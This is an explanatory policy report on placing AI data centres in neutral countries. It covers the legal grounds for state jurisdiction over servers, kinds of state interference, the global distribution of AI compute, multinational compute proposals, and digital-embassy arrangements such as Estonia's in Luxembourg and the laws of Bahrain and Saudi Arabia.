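# Hosting AI computing in neutral countries: can data-centre location protect against state interference?

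## What a neutral host is meant to protect against

Neutral hosting of AI means placing the computers that train or run advanced AI systems in a country that stays out of the conflicts of the people who depend on them. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed it in several forms. Most want to ensure that no powerful state can seize the system, read what it holds, switch it off or use it against others. Some also want a place where rival states can check each other's AI work. The idea appeals in large part because most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, and American companies own most of them.

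Suppose that Brazil's health ministry sorts patient records with an AI model whose weights, the numbers produced by training, are stored on servers in Switzerland. An American company runs the data centre, using chips designed in the United States. The Swiss government can send police into the building, seek a court order for its records or have the power cut. The American government can't send police there, but it can order the company's headquarters to copy the data or end the service, and it can refuse export licences for replacement chips. Brazil can regulate its own ministry and the company's business in Brazil, but it has little control over the servers. A state with no legal connection to the ministry, the company or the data centre can still hack or bomb the servers. Swiss neutrality helps with only some of these dangers.

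In this example, Switzerland is the host state, the country where the data centre stands. The Brazilian ministry is the guest, meaning the foreign government, company or international body whose work runs there. The American company is the operator, which runs the data centre or the cloud service in it. The operator's home state is the United States, whose law governs the company because it is headquartered or incorporated there.

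The guest is buying compute, the processing capacity (mostly specialised AI chips) that developers use to train and run models. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that inference benefits from being near its users, because distance slows the answers, while training can happen almost anywhere. A state that breaks into a training site finds training data and an unfinished model. At an inference site it finds whatever users have typed in and the finished weights, which anyone with a copy and enough chips can run.

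A real site with a similar mix of nationalities is being built in Abu Dhabi. According to the research group Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (updated November 2026), the Emirati company G42 probably owns the chips and the American developer OpenAI is the user. Reported export agreements suggest that G42, the American cloud company Oracle or both can acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The Emirati government can act on the site and on G42. The American government can act on OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia, and it has already used its position to limit whom Gulf data centres may serve, through restrictions that come with American hardware (Arab Gulf States Institute, *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI*, October 2026). Taiwan also matters because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's annual AI Index (2026).

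### The legal grounds for a state's claim

Territory is the most familiar basis for a state's jurisdiction. A state has authority over people, property and conduct inside its borders, including a foreign company's servers, and it has officers there to enforce its decisions.

The second ground is nationality. A state may give orders to its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a study of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, describes operators as "jurisdictional hooks" because they give a government a legal basis to claim authority over a data centre in another country. It notes that the United States and China have both passed laws that compel their companies to answer government requests for data wherever the data is stored.

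A state may also claim authority over conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. Richardson and colleagues treat this as a branch of the territorial principle. Brazil could invoke it if a leak in Switzerland exposed Brazilian patients. It is the loosest of the grounds, because an AI service has effects in every country where it has users.

Several governments can therefore have a credible claim to the same server at once. A claim alone doesn't give a government control, which depends, according to Richardson and colleagues, on enforcement power, company cooperation and existing international agreements. International law gives a state some room to make rules about conduct abroad, but generally forbids it to send officers to enforce them on foreign soil without consent. An American order takes effect on a server in Switzerland only if somebody obeys it, normally the company's own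 staff. A company with no people, assets or customers in the United States, and no need of American suppliers, could ignore the order with little risk, but few companies that run large AI data centres fit that description.

A country's companies can hold many more or fewer positions in the AI supply chain than its territory does. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divided the supply chain into 137 elements and recorded which countries hold positions in it through their companies and which through their territory. Companies with Swiss headquarters are linked to nine positions, while production and operations on Swiss soil are linked to one. For Vietnam the numbers are one and four. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of link by itself establishes government control. On these numbers, a Swiss data centre would have to import most of its equipment, and every foreign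 supplier is answerable to its own government.

### Five kinds of interference

A large AI data centre contains specialised chips, proprietary software, training data and model weights. States can interfere with these in five ways. Depending on the method, the victim may lose secrecy (someone else reads the data or the weights), availability (the service stops), integrity (the system no longer does what its owner thinks it does) or the asset itself.

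| Kind of interference | What the state does | What the victim loses |
|---|---|---|
| Compelled disclosure | Orders the operator to hand over data or weights | Secrecy |
| Compelled shutdown or denial of supply | Orders the operator to end a service, or blocks chips, software or repairs | Availability |
| Seizure | Takes over the building or removes the machines | The asset and its availability, and secrecy if the contents are readable |
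| Covert access | Breaks in secretly, over the network or through an insider | Secrecy, and integrity if it alters anything |
| Physical attack | Damages the building, its power or its cooling | Availability, and often the asset |

A customer may not find out about compelled disclosure, because the service keeps running and the law may forbid the operator to tell the customer about the order. The loss is also permanent, since nobody can recall a copied set of weights. Both the host state and the operator's home state can give such an order. Brookings, writing about risks to the United States, discusses only orders from the host state, where a foreign government compels an American company to disclose data or alter its operations. A Brazilian ministry using an American company also has to consider orders from the US government.

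A prominent example of denial of supply is the US export-control directive of 12 June 2026, which ordered the developer Anthropic to shut out users who were not American, days after it had released its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Future Society, a think tank, includes the case in *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026), its survey of the arguments for a European build-out. The order was addressed to the company, so a customer could not have escaped it by asking for servers in a different country. Supply can also be denied more slowly, through hardware. A data centre that can no longer get new chips or spare parts keeps running for a while, then falls behind and eventually fails.

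Seizure is mainly a danger from the host, which controls the police and physical access to the site. Some chips are easier to remove than others. Brookings observes that Nvidia's standalone H100 and H200 chips are portable enough to smuggle, whereas the Cerebras WSE-3 is much harder to steal. A host that keeps the chips running can use them for its own purposes, which makes seizure a problem for third countries as well as for the owner. The host may not even have to seize anything to benefit. Large data centres are expensive and slow to replace, so the mere possibility of seizure can give the host leverage in an unrelated dispute. Brookings lists this dependency as a separate risk.

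Any capable intelligence service can attempt covert access, which requires neither legal authority nor a presence in the host state. If an intruder copies the model's weights, they are no longer secret. Changing the weights may be worse, because the owner still trusts the model. A ministry would notice within minutes that its system had stopped working, but it might take months to notice that the system had begun to give wrong results for a particular group of patients.

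Cloud companies face a real risk of physical attack. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East. Brookings reports structural damage, interrupted power and further damage from fire-suppression water. Iranian state media said that the Revolutionary Guard had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. An attacker can take a large cluster offline without hitting the chips, by disabling transformers, generators or cooling. An agreement between guest and host does not bind an outside attacker, and Brookings notes that no such agreement can guarantee the building's physical safety.

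### Three meanings of "neutral"

Switzerland and Austria are permanently neutral in law. They have bound themselves, even in peacetime, to stay out of wars between other states. This status is most relevant to physical attack, because the law of neutrality protects neutral territory in war and imposes duties on the neutral state in return. It is much less relevant to court orders or export licences.

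Non-alignment is a policy, so a later government can change it without breaking any law. India, for example, has long avoided formal military alliances with the great powers, and a guest might hope that such a host would refuse a great power's request to cut someone off. But a non-aligned state may still want favours from the United States or China.

"Neutral" often means only that a country has a reputation for stable courts, careful officials and respect for contracts. Luxembourg has that reputation, so a guest who fears arbitrary seizure by the host may reasonably prefer it to many countries with a better claim to legal neutrality. But Luxembourg is also a founding member of NATO, so a guest who fears a war between NATO and Russia should not prefer it to those countries.

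None of these three kinds of neutrality changes the law that governs an American operator in the United States or a Chinese one in China. A country can be neutral in all three ways and still contain data centres that a foreign government can interfere with by writing to the operator's head office.

### Promising not to interfere, and being unable to

A host state that signs a treaty or passes a law protecting a guest's servers promises not to interfere with them, but it can still do so through its police, its courts and its control of the grid. The promise may be very reliable, especially if breaking it would drive away the state's other guests. But relying on it means predicting how future governments will behave under pressures nobody has yet seen.

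A protection is guaranteed in the strict sense only if the host is unable to breach it, whatever its intentions. For example, if the guest encrypts its stored weights and keeps the key in another country, a host that takes the disks cannot read them.

A safeguard that makes one state unable to do one thing may not stop that state from doing something else, or stop another state from doing the same thing. Disk encryption doesn't protect against a power cut, and chips normally have to decrypt a model's weights to use them, so a model is harder to protect while it runs than in storage. No treaty or encryption scheme can make a host state unable to shut down a data centre on its own soil. The best a guest can do to keep its service available is to run a second copy in another country, under a different operator if possible, so that losing one site reduces capacity but doesn't end the service.

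Promises are similarly limited because they bind only whoever makes them. If an American company operates a data centre in Switzerland, the Swiss government can promise that its own police will not enter the building, but not that the American government will leave the company alone.

### Where the world's AI compute is

These distinctions matter more because AI compute is spread unevenly. According to the most recent estimate, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (27 October 2026), 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%. The estimate is based on customs records and domestic production data.

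| Region | AI compute added since 2022 (Epoch AI, October 2026) | AI supercomputing capacity (The Future Society, August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | about 75% |
| China | about 10% | about 15% |
| European Union | part of the remaining 18% | about 5% |
| Gulf states | part of the remaining 18% | part of the remaining 5% or so |

The columns do not show a decline in China's share between August and October. The Future Society's American and Chinese figures match an older count, made by Epoch AI in May 2025 from a sample of known chip clusters. The customs-based estimate is the better guide to where chips have gone, but the choice of unit still matters. In *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) wrote that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but much less by performance because it relies on weaker chips. The article put the American share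 of new compute at 78% for the first half of 2026, so the gap is growing.

All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one cluster that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, *The Compute Coalition*, 2026).

Much of the Gulf's planned capacity has not been built yet. Epoch AI projects that the Abu Dhabi site will hold the equivalent of about 2 million Nvidia H100 chips in early 2028. That is about 12% of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counted worldwide. The site's share of the total will be much smaller by 2028, because the capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The Iranian strikes have also made the plans less certain. AGSI reports that in September the UAE was reconsidering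 the design of its flagship campus, possibly to disperse the buildings and protect them better, while G42 maintained that construction was on schedule.

Ownership of AI compute is about as concentrated as its location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A government that moves its AI work outside the United States is therefore still quite likely to rent the chips from an American company.

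## Who wants AI hosted in neutral countries, and how much capacity those countries have

Few of the people who want AI computing moved abroad ask for a neutral country. Some want American companies to keep part of their compute where the US government has less control over it. Others want mid-sized countries to pool their resources so that neither the United States nor China can cut them off. Neutrality comes up mostly in proposals modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory outside Geneva. The European Union's version may leave Switzerland out.

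### Distance from Washington

Simon Grimm argues in *Building liberal compute* that European governments should persuade American AI companies to build data centres in Europe. These would mainly run inference, because European copyright and data laws make training difficult and demand for inference keeps growing. OpenAI was already using half of its compute for inference in mid-2025.

The plan is meant to protect both Europeans and American AI companies from the US government. The government would find it harder to cut off Europeans if several American companies served them from European soil. The companies would gain what Grimm calls an "escape valve". A government hostile enough to cut off Europe might also turn on a developer such as Anthropic, which could hold out longer if it had compute abroad. Grimm describes a move against a developer as speculative and unlikely.

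Both benefits depend on how far a company can defy its own government. Servers in Frankfurt would physically allow Anthropic to ignore an order like the June 2026 directive, but its executives, its bank accounts and most of its other data centres would still be in the United States.

In early 2026 some Europeans hoped that Anthropic itself would move to Europe. In late February Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, had demanded that the company drop contract clauses barring the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth declared it a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never applied to an American company. According to Deutsche Welle's *AI: Could Germany adopt Anthropic?* (2026), Matthias Mieves, the digital policy spokesman of Germany's Social Democrats, then wrote to Chancellor Friedrich Merz and the president of the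 European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen. He asked them to offer Anthropic a base in a city such as Berlin, Paris or Munich, European investors and a guarantee of future partnership. Mieves thought success was unlikely. Daniel Abbou, who heads the German AI industry association, doubted that a company so dependent on Amazon, Google and American capital markets could "pack their cases and jump on a plane".

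Compute was the larger obstacle. The policy analyst Anton Leicht noted in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that Anthropic had around a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming online through Rainier, a 2.2 GW campus. All the public supercomputers in the EU's EuroHPC programme had roughly 57,000 AI chips combined. Anthropic might also have lost its American data centres if it moved. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* concludes that the executive branch would probably block the departure. Leicht also thought a public offer would hurt Anthropic, which would have to reject it visibly to avoid further retaliation.

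Leicht would rather see American developers place a sizeable minority of their compute in allied democracies. This would give the host government leverage, because it could shut the data centre down if the company broke its contract to supply the country with AI. For the company, this is the compelled shutdown that a neutral host is supposed to prevent. He answers that a government can switch off a data centre wherever it is, and that a company is safer if no single government can switch off all of its data centres. This is a good argument for spreading compute over several countries that are unlikely to act together, but they don't have to be neutral.

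### Access that nobody can cut

Governments that buy AI from abroad have their own reasons to want compute outside the United States and China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published by the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, proposes that "AI bridge powers" train frontier models together. These are countries with researchers, data and some compute, but not enough to keep up alone. The partnership would protect its members from both the United States and China. A country that relies on American or Chinese models risks data theft, worse service or a complete cut-off, while a country that avoids them may fall behind economically and militarily.

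The plan covers training and leaves decisions about inference to the members. Training would take place at a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states. Abecassis and colleagues don't name a host country, but they say the partnership should minimise its use of compute that is located in non-member states or owned by foreign companies. An American-owned data centre in Switzerland would be foreign-owned and, unless Switzerland joined, also in a non-member state. They accept that the partnership would still depend on American companies for most of its chips.

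Their projections show why a single country would struggle. They expect the hardware for the leading cluster to cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. By the count they use, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, against 1,079,000 in the United States.

In *The Moonshot* (2026), written just after the June directive, Leicht estimates that the same ambition would cost much more, roughly $500 billion over four years, including at least 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and 5–6 GW of power. His figure is higher partly because it includes the compute that researchers need for experiments and for their own coding agents, as well as the final training runs. He suggests Australia, Canada and Norway as hosts for the compute, and he is worried about the American government. Leicht admits that some readers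 will take the essay as proof that the project could never happen. By comparison, five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy propose a compute coalition with nearly the opposite purpose. The United States would lead it, and its members would try to stay ahead of China and other authoritarian governments in AI. Allied democracies would host data centres for training and inference, partly because American grids are short of power and American voters increasingly dislike data centres. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy call allied worries about American reliability understandable, but they consider American technology and capital indispensable. A member would have more bargaining power than a country with no data centres, but no protection against an order from the US government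 to an American operator.

### A CERN for AI

When CERN was established in 1954, its founders chose a site in Switzerland to keep the laboratory neutral and open to scientists from many countries. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'* contrasts this history with the plans von der Leyen announced in Paris in February 2025. She promised €200 billion of investment and said Europe wanted to repeat CERN's success. A Commission spokeswoman later said the initiative was normally for EU countries and the comparison with CERN was symbolic. The Swiss communications ministry said it was open to such a collaboration but had held no concrete talks about joining or hosting one.

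Unlike CERN, the plan would spread its sites across the member states and cover commercial technology as well as research. It is meant mainly to give Europe its own capacity for training large models, which would reduce its dependence on the United States and China. The EU also excludes non-members from some projects it considers strategic, such as those in cyber security. Andrea Rizzoli, an AI researcher in Lugano, told Swissinfo that politics alone would decide whether Switzerland took part. Progress has been slow. According to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, construction had not begun by June 2026 on the large "gigafactories" at the centre of the plan.

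CERN is also an imperfect precedent because it does basic research. A government that seized its accelerator would learn little beyond what is already published in journals, but one that copied a frontier model's weights would have the project's main product. The host of an AI laboratory therefore faces a much greater temptation than Switzerland does with CERN.

Some proposals go beyond Europe and would put the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all human work, under joint control. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* describes a single, highly secure facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI development. Every member would have to trust the country that hosted the facility.

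A more detailed plan, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), would put half of the project's data centres in the United States and the rest in the other founding countries. The suggested founders are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, none of which is neutral. The project would mainly train models, and would contract one or more companies to do so.

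Forethought's plan is again meant to guard against the American government, which would hold 52% of the votes and might take over the data centres once AGI existed. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. Each founder would also keep part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before the weights could be decrypted. If the United States broke away, the eight other founders could shut down the American sites. They would still have half the data centres and enough members to decrypt the weights and carry on. Forethought relies on dispersal and technical controls for the protection that CERN's founders sought in Swiss neutrality.

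### What the candidate hosts can offer

Switzerland has the best claim to neutrality but very little compute. The table compares its national supercomputer with larger sites elsewhere. The power figures for the Gulf and Meta's Hyperion come from Grimm, and those for Rainier come from Leicht. For Norway, details of the chips come from ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*, and the state of construction comes from Fenstad's *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (2026).

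| Site | Power | Chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alps, Switzerland | about 7 MW | roughly 10,000 Nvidia chips | Running since 2024 |
| Narvik, Norway | 230 MW planned, 520 MW hoped for | more than 30,000 Nvidia Rubin chips for Microsoft, on top of an earlier order | Buildings for 100 MW under contract, due in 2027 |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | 5 GW planned | equivalent of about 2 million H100s projected for early 2028 | Under construction |
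| Rainier, United States | 2.2 GW | around 1 million Trainium2 | Coming online in early 2026 |
| Hyperion, United States | 2 GW, later 5 GW | no published total | Planned |

The Alps supercomputer cost around CHF100 million, or about $120 million, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland's uphill climb to AI sovereignty*. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the hardware for the leading cluster in 2025 cost $3 billion, about 25 times as much. Alexander Ilic, who heads the AI centre at ETH Zurich, expects Switzerland to need 20 to 100 times its present computing power within ten years. Grimm reluctantly leaves Switzerland off his list of hosts because it has so little open space. Switzerland's offer to host digital embassies, which keep a foreign government's systems under that government's law, better suits its size.

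Norway has land and cheap hydropower, but its best-known project has shrunk. In *Introducing Stargate Norway* (July 2025), OpenAI promised 100,000 Nvidia chips at Narvik by the end of 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted about half of the first 230 MW but never signed a deal. Microsoft rented the capacity instead, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). Microsoft will get the chips from 2027. Grimm, who cites the site as a European success, still says OpenAI is building it at 520 MW, and Fenstad still called OpenAI the customer in September 2026.

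The operator, a British company called Nscale, has larger plans in Norway and has asked for up to 1 GW in Hemnes, further south. The queue for grid connections is already full, so others would have to drop out first, as Valle reported in *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* (2026). In August 2026 Nscale signed a $45 billion contract for about 460 MW, reportedly with Anthropic, as Digi.no reported in *Bloomberg: Aker-selskap inngikk stor datasenterkontrakt med Anthropic* (2026). That capacity will be in West Virginia, so Anthropic had apparently bought more compute in the United States six months after its dispute with the Pentagon, even though the operator was also building in the Arctic.

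Iceland and Singapore are smaller still. Iceland's geothermal and hydroelectric plants generate about 20 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, most of which goes to aluminium smelters. A 500 MW data centre running all year would use 4.4 TWh, more than a fifth of that output. Singapore paused approvals for new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because it is short of land and power. In 2024 it made room for at least 300 MW more across the whole industry, about a seventh of Rainier's capacity.

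Among these candidates, only the Gulf has plans on the American scale. The UAE government can tell its state-owned utilities to put AI first. Before the war with Iran, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimated that a 100 MW data centre there would take about 22 months from approval to first operation, compared with 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. These estimates exclude the search for a site and the early permits. Power supply limits the Gulf less than it limits Iceland. Running a 5 GW campus around the clock would take about 5% of the 800 TWh that the Gulf states generated in 2023.

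War is the larger problem. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy cite an estimate that the price of war insurance rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for every $100 million of cover. In their model of ten countries, the UAE starts as the most profitable location but falls to sixth if the conflict is long. India ranks fifth and may be the most promising non-aligned host. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the Gulf, but one 100 MW data centre in Mumbai took six years to open after the developer bought the land.

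Europe's higher electricity prices add relatively little to the cost of a large data centre. Grimm puts them at about $90 per megawatt-hour, against $48 in the United States. For a 500 MW site running all year, the difference comes to about $180 million. Global Construction Review's *OpenAI, Nscale and Aker to build massive 'Stargate' datacentre in Norway* reports that Nscale and its partner Aker together committed about $1 billion for the first phase at Narvik, which is 20 MW. At that rate, a 500 MW site would cost around $25 billion to build, and the extra electricity would add less than 1% of that each year. Delay is more expensive than high electricity prices. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy calculate that a year's wait costs the owner of a 100 MW American data centre $543 million over its life, which is more than the owner would lose if the electricity price doubled. A neutral country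 that wants large data centres should probably give shortening its grid queue priority over lowering electricity prices.

### What a 500 MW site could do

If a neutral country built a 500 MW site, roughly the size Stargate Norway was meant to reach, it would hold slightly fewer than 250,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, more than four times as many AI chips as the whole of EuroHPC. This assumes the same ratio of chips to power as OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which ran an estimated 100,000 GB200s on a little over 200 MW at the end of 2025.

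Developers don't publish the compute behind their latest models, so any estimate of the neutral site's share of a training run depends on an assumption about the run's size. If a developer filled a 2.2 GW campus, the size of Rainier, with the same chips as the neutral site and used all of it for a three-month training run, the 500 MW neutral site could do about 23% of the work (500/2,200) in that time. It would need just over 13 months to do the whole run alone. Newer chips that did twice as much work per watt would double the neutral site's share, unless the developer bought them too.

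As a rough check, if the site costs $25 billion and its owner writes that off over four years, three months of use are worth about $1.6 billion. That would cover a leading training run in 2026, which Abecassis and colleagues project will cost $1.1 billion. But they also cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who expected runs of $5–10 billion by 2026, and three months of use would cover only 16–31% of one of those. The share therefore depends heavily on how much leading developers now spend, and their budgets have been growing fast. If the high figures are right, a 500 MW site would be useful in a joint project but could not keep a developer at the frontier by itself.

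A group of countries could split a run between several sites, but concentrated compute still has some advantage, and each host could interrupt its part of the work. The same run would take five and a half years on the 100 MW now under contract at Narvik.

Capacity is much less of a constraint for inference. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that a 100 MW site with Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month at current prices. A 500 MW site could therefore sell almost $1 billion of computing a month, far more than a single ministry would need. A machine the size of Alps would probably be enough for the Brazilian health ministry that sorts patient records. A neutral site where rival states only checked samples of each other's AI work could also be fairly small.

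Small hosts can therefore run AI for foreign governments even if they can't train frontier models. But the ministry would still be using a model somebody else trained. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out that a version running in a local data centre falls behind unless the developer keeps supplying updates.

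## How digital embassies give foreign computing legal immunity

A government that runs its AI abroad can ask the host state to give up some of its powers over the servers. If the host agrees, they can set up a digital embassy, or data embassy, which is a computing facility that a treaty or the host's law keeps under the guest state's law. Estonia set up the first one in Luxembourg, under an agreement the two governments signed in June 2017.

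Estonia wanted a backup for its government records after cyberattacks in 2007 knocked out banks, newspapers and government websites. It first tried a commercial public cloud with Microsoft in 2014, but Euronews (2019) reported that this didn't give it the control it wanted. It now rents space from Luxembourg's government, for €200,000 to €300,000 a year at the time of that report. According to GovInsider's *Estonia sets up "data embassy" in Luxembourg*, Estonia planned to keep copies of ten "priority databases" there, including the treasury's information system, the pension and business registers and the database of identity documents.

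### What Luxembourg agreed to

The agreement has ten short articles. The Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi No 7185* (2017), the bill to approve it, contains its text and the Luxembourg government's commentary. Luxembourg provides a dedicated space in a data centre, and Estonia installs its own equipment there.

Article 3 makes the space inviolable. Luxembourg may not search it, requisition it or let a creditor enforce a debt against it. Luxembourg officials, including judges, soldiers and police officers, may not enter without approval from Estonia's appointed representative. Luxembourg may presume that approval in a fire or another emergency that endangers safety and needs immediate action.

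Articles 5 and 6 protect the contents separately. Estonia's equipment and software licences are immune from every form of legal process. The data and information systems have the status of Estonian state archives, which are inviolable in their own right. If firefighters enter during a fire, the presumed approval seems to cover only their entry, so nobody may copy the disks.

Luxembourg must also deliver the space in full working order and protect it from intrusion and damage to the same standard as its own facilities. The commentary equates this with NATO standards of physical security. Luxembourg may not censor or restrict the site's communications, and Estonia may encrypt them however it likes. If an event beyond either government's control cuts the connection, Luxembourg must give the site the same priority as a diplomatic mission.

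A dispute that the two governments can't settle by negotiation goes to a tribunal of three arbitrators, whose decision is final. Each government appoints one arbitrator within two months, and those two choose a president who is a citizen of neither country. If the tribunal is still incomplete after three months, either government can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to fill the empty seats. Luxembourg therefore can't block a case by refusing to name an arbitrator.

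Either side may end the agreement for any reason with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg must then hand the archives and equipment only to Estonia's authorised representative. If it cannot identify one, it must guard them like its own archives until a legal representative of Estonia comes forward. That clause would matter most if another country occupied Estonia and two rival governments claimed the records, because Luxembourg would have to decide which government was legal.

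### Why the site is not an embassy

Under the agreement, Luxembourg gave up its power to enforce its decisions in the server room. No article transfers territory or puts Estonian law in force there, and the agreement itself is subject to international and EU law, supplemented by the law of Luxembourg. Siim Sikkut, then the Estonian government's chief information officer, went further than the text when he told Euronews that "it's our territory, our jurisdiction". The practical effect is similar, though, since Estonia is the only state left that can lawfully give orders about the data.

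The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which protects ordinary embassies, would not have been enough to protect Estonia's servers in Luxembourg. The two governments stated this in the preamble to their agreement, and Luxembourg adds in its commentary that the site does not qualify as an embassy either legally or diplomatically. The Convention covers the premises and archives of a diplomatic mission, whose job is to represent one state in another. The servers hold copies of government records such as the pension register, which is not diplomatic work, and no diplomats work at the site. Servers in Estonia's actual embassy would have had a stronger claim to protection, but few embassies have the power, cooling and security of a data centre.

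The agreement borrows much of the Convention's wording, but it is weaker in two respects. It makes an exception for fires, whereas the Convention requires the host to get the head of mission's consent to enter even then. The Convention also gives diplomats personal immunity, while the agreement gives none to the people who look after the servers.

Monaco followed Estonia. Its "e-embassy" in Luxembourg opened in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

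### Immunity by statute

A treaty takes time to negotiate and covers only one guest. A host can instead pass a law that protects whole categories of guests. Bahrain did this with *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018*, available in English from the Legislation & Legal Opinion Commission (2018).

Bahrain's Council of Ministers designates the foreign states and the data centres that the law covers. A customer from a designated state can be a government body or a private company. The customer's content falls under the exclusive jurisdiction of the courts and authorities of the state where the customer is domiciled or established. Those authorities can send binding orders, such as orders to disclose data, directly to the provider in Bahrain. The provider must give Bahrain's Attorney General a copy of each order, and Bahraini officials must enforce a final order if the foreign authorities ask them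 to.

The definition of content should cover AI models, whether the customer uploads them finished or trains them in Bahrain, because it includes both the software and data that a customer uploads and the "computational results" that the customer gets from the service. It doesn't cover the building, the servers or the power supply. A guest that wants those protected too would need a treaty, which the law allows for.

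Saudi Arabia has drafted a more ambitious version, the Global AI Hub Law, which its communications regulator opened for consultation on 14 April 2025 (CST, 2025). The draft defines three types of hub, each of which is a data centre or a physically separate part of one.

A private hub is for a foreign government's sole use and requires a bilateral agreement with Saudi Arabia. It is the closest to Estonia's arrangement but can go further by extending immunity to staff. Saudi officials could enter only to deal with critical threats, such as fires and "national emergencies" (O'Connell 2025, *KSA*). A national emergency can cover much more than a fire, so the guest government should want the agreement to define the term.

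An extended hub also needs a bilateral agreement, but a company runs it and can use it to serve its own customers under the guest country's law. The guest government has to vouch for the company's compliance. According to CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025), the draft does not make clear whether the company would have a private hub's immunities.

A virtual hub belongs to a provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia. The provider's foreign customers keep their content under their home countries' law. Saudi Arabia must approve those countries, but Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) notes that no bilateral agreement is needed. The customers get no diplomatic privileges.

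| | Estonia–Luxembourg | Bahrain's law | Saudi private hub (draft) | Saudi virtual hub (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible guests | Estonia | Public bodies and companies from designated states | Governments with a bilateral agreement | Customers from approved states |
| What the protection covers | Space, equipment, data, communications | Content | Staff, premises, communications, data, technology | Content |
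| When the host may step in | Fire or similar emergency | No exception stated | Fire or national emergency | Suspected harm to Saudi Arabia or another state |
| Time before protection ends | 24 months | 120 days | 120 days or more | 120 days or more |

The host has the broadest power to intervene in virtual hubs. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law* quotes a clause that lets the authorities "take action" if they reasonably consider that hosting the content could harm the kingdom "or any other state", or interfere in another state's internal affairs. A third country could therefore ask the Saudi government to act against a guest's model, for instance because the guest used it for intelligence work. The Saudi cabinet could also end an agreement or withdraw an approval for any type of hub to protect national security or sovereignty, or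 if diplomatic relations ended.

The notice periods matter more for AI than for records. A guest can copy a database or a set of weights to another country in days, but it then needs chips to run the model. Based on Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's estimates of construction times, Luxembourg's 24 months' notice would be just enough for a guest to build a replacement data centre in the fastest countries. With 120 days' notice, it would have to find spare capacity to rent.

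Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law is not yet binding. The consultation closed on 14 May 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Communications, Space, and Technology Commission closes consultation on draft Global AI Hub* (2025) shows no later step in its timeline. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* lists the law as a draft not in force. Some investors doubt that enacting it would provide much certainty. "Who decides the law in Saudi Arabia?" asked Stephen Beard of the property firm Knight Frank, in Computer Weekly's *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope*. Bahrain could likewise amend its decree, so a guest under either system depends on the host government's restraint.

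### India, Switzerland and a common framework

India may both keep its own data in digital embassies abroad and host data for other countries. On 19 January 2026 it agreed with the UAE to explore digital embassies, its first official diplomatic step of this kind, according to IMPRI's *The future of Statehood in Cyberspace* (2026). The UAE had already made data-embassy agreements with France and Italy, as Computer Weekly reported. India also wants to host foreign data in GIFT City, a financial district in Gujarat.

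CLT-NLIU's *Can India Host Data Embassies* (2026), from a law school in Bhopal, argues that this second ambition is incompatible with India's present law. It reasons that a data embassy would lie outside India's territorial jurisdiction, so nobody could lawfully impose the duties in India's data protection act there. The Luxembourg agreement suggests a simpler solution, in which the site remains on the host's territory and the host gives up specific powers over it. India would still need a treaty, and probably a statute, to do the same.

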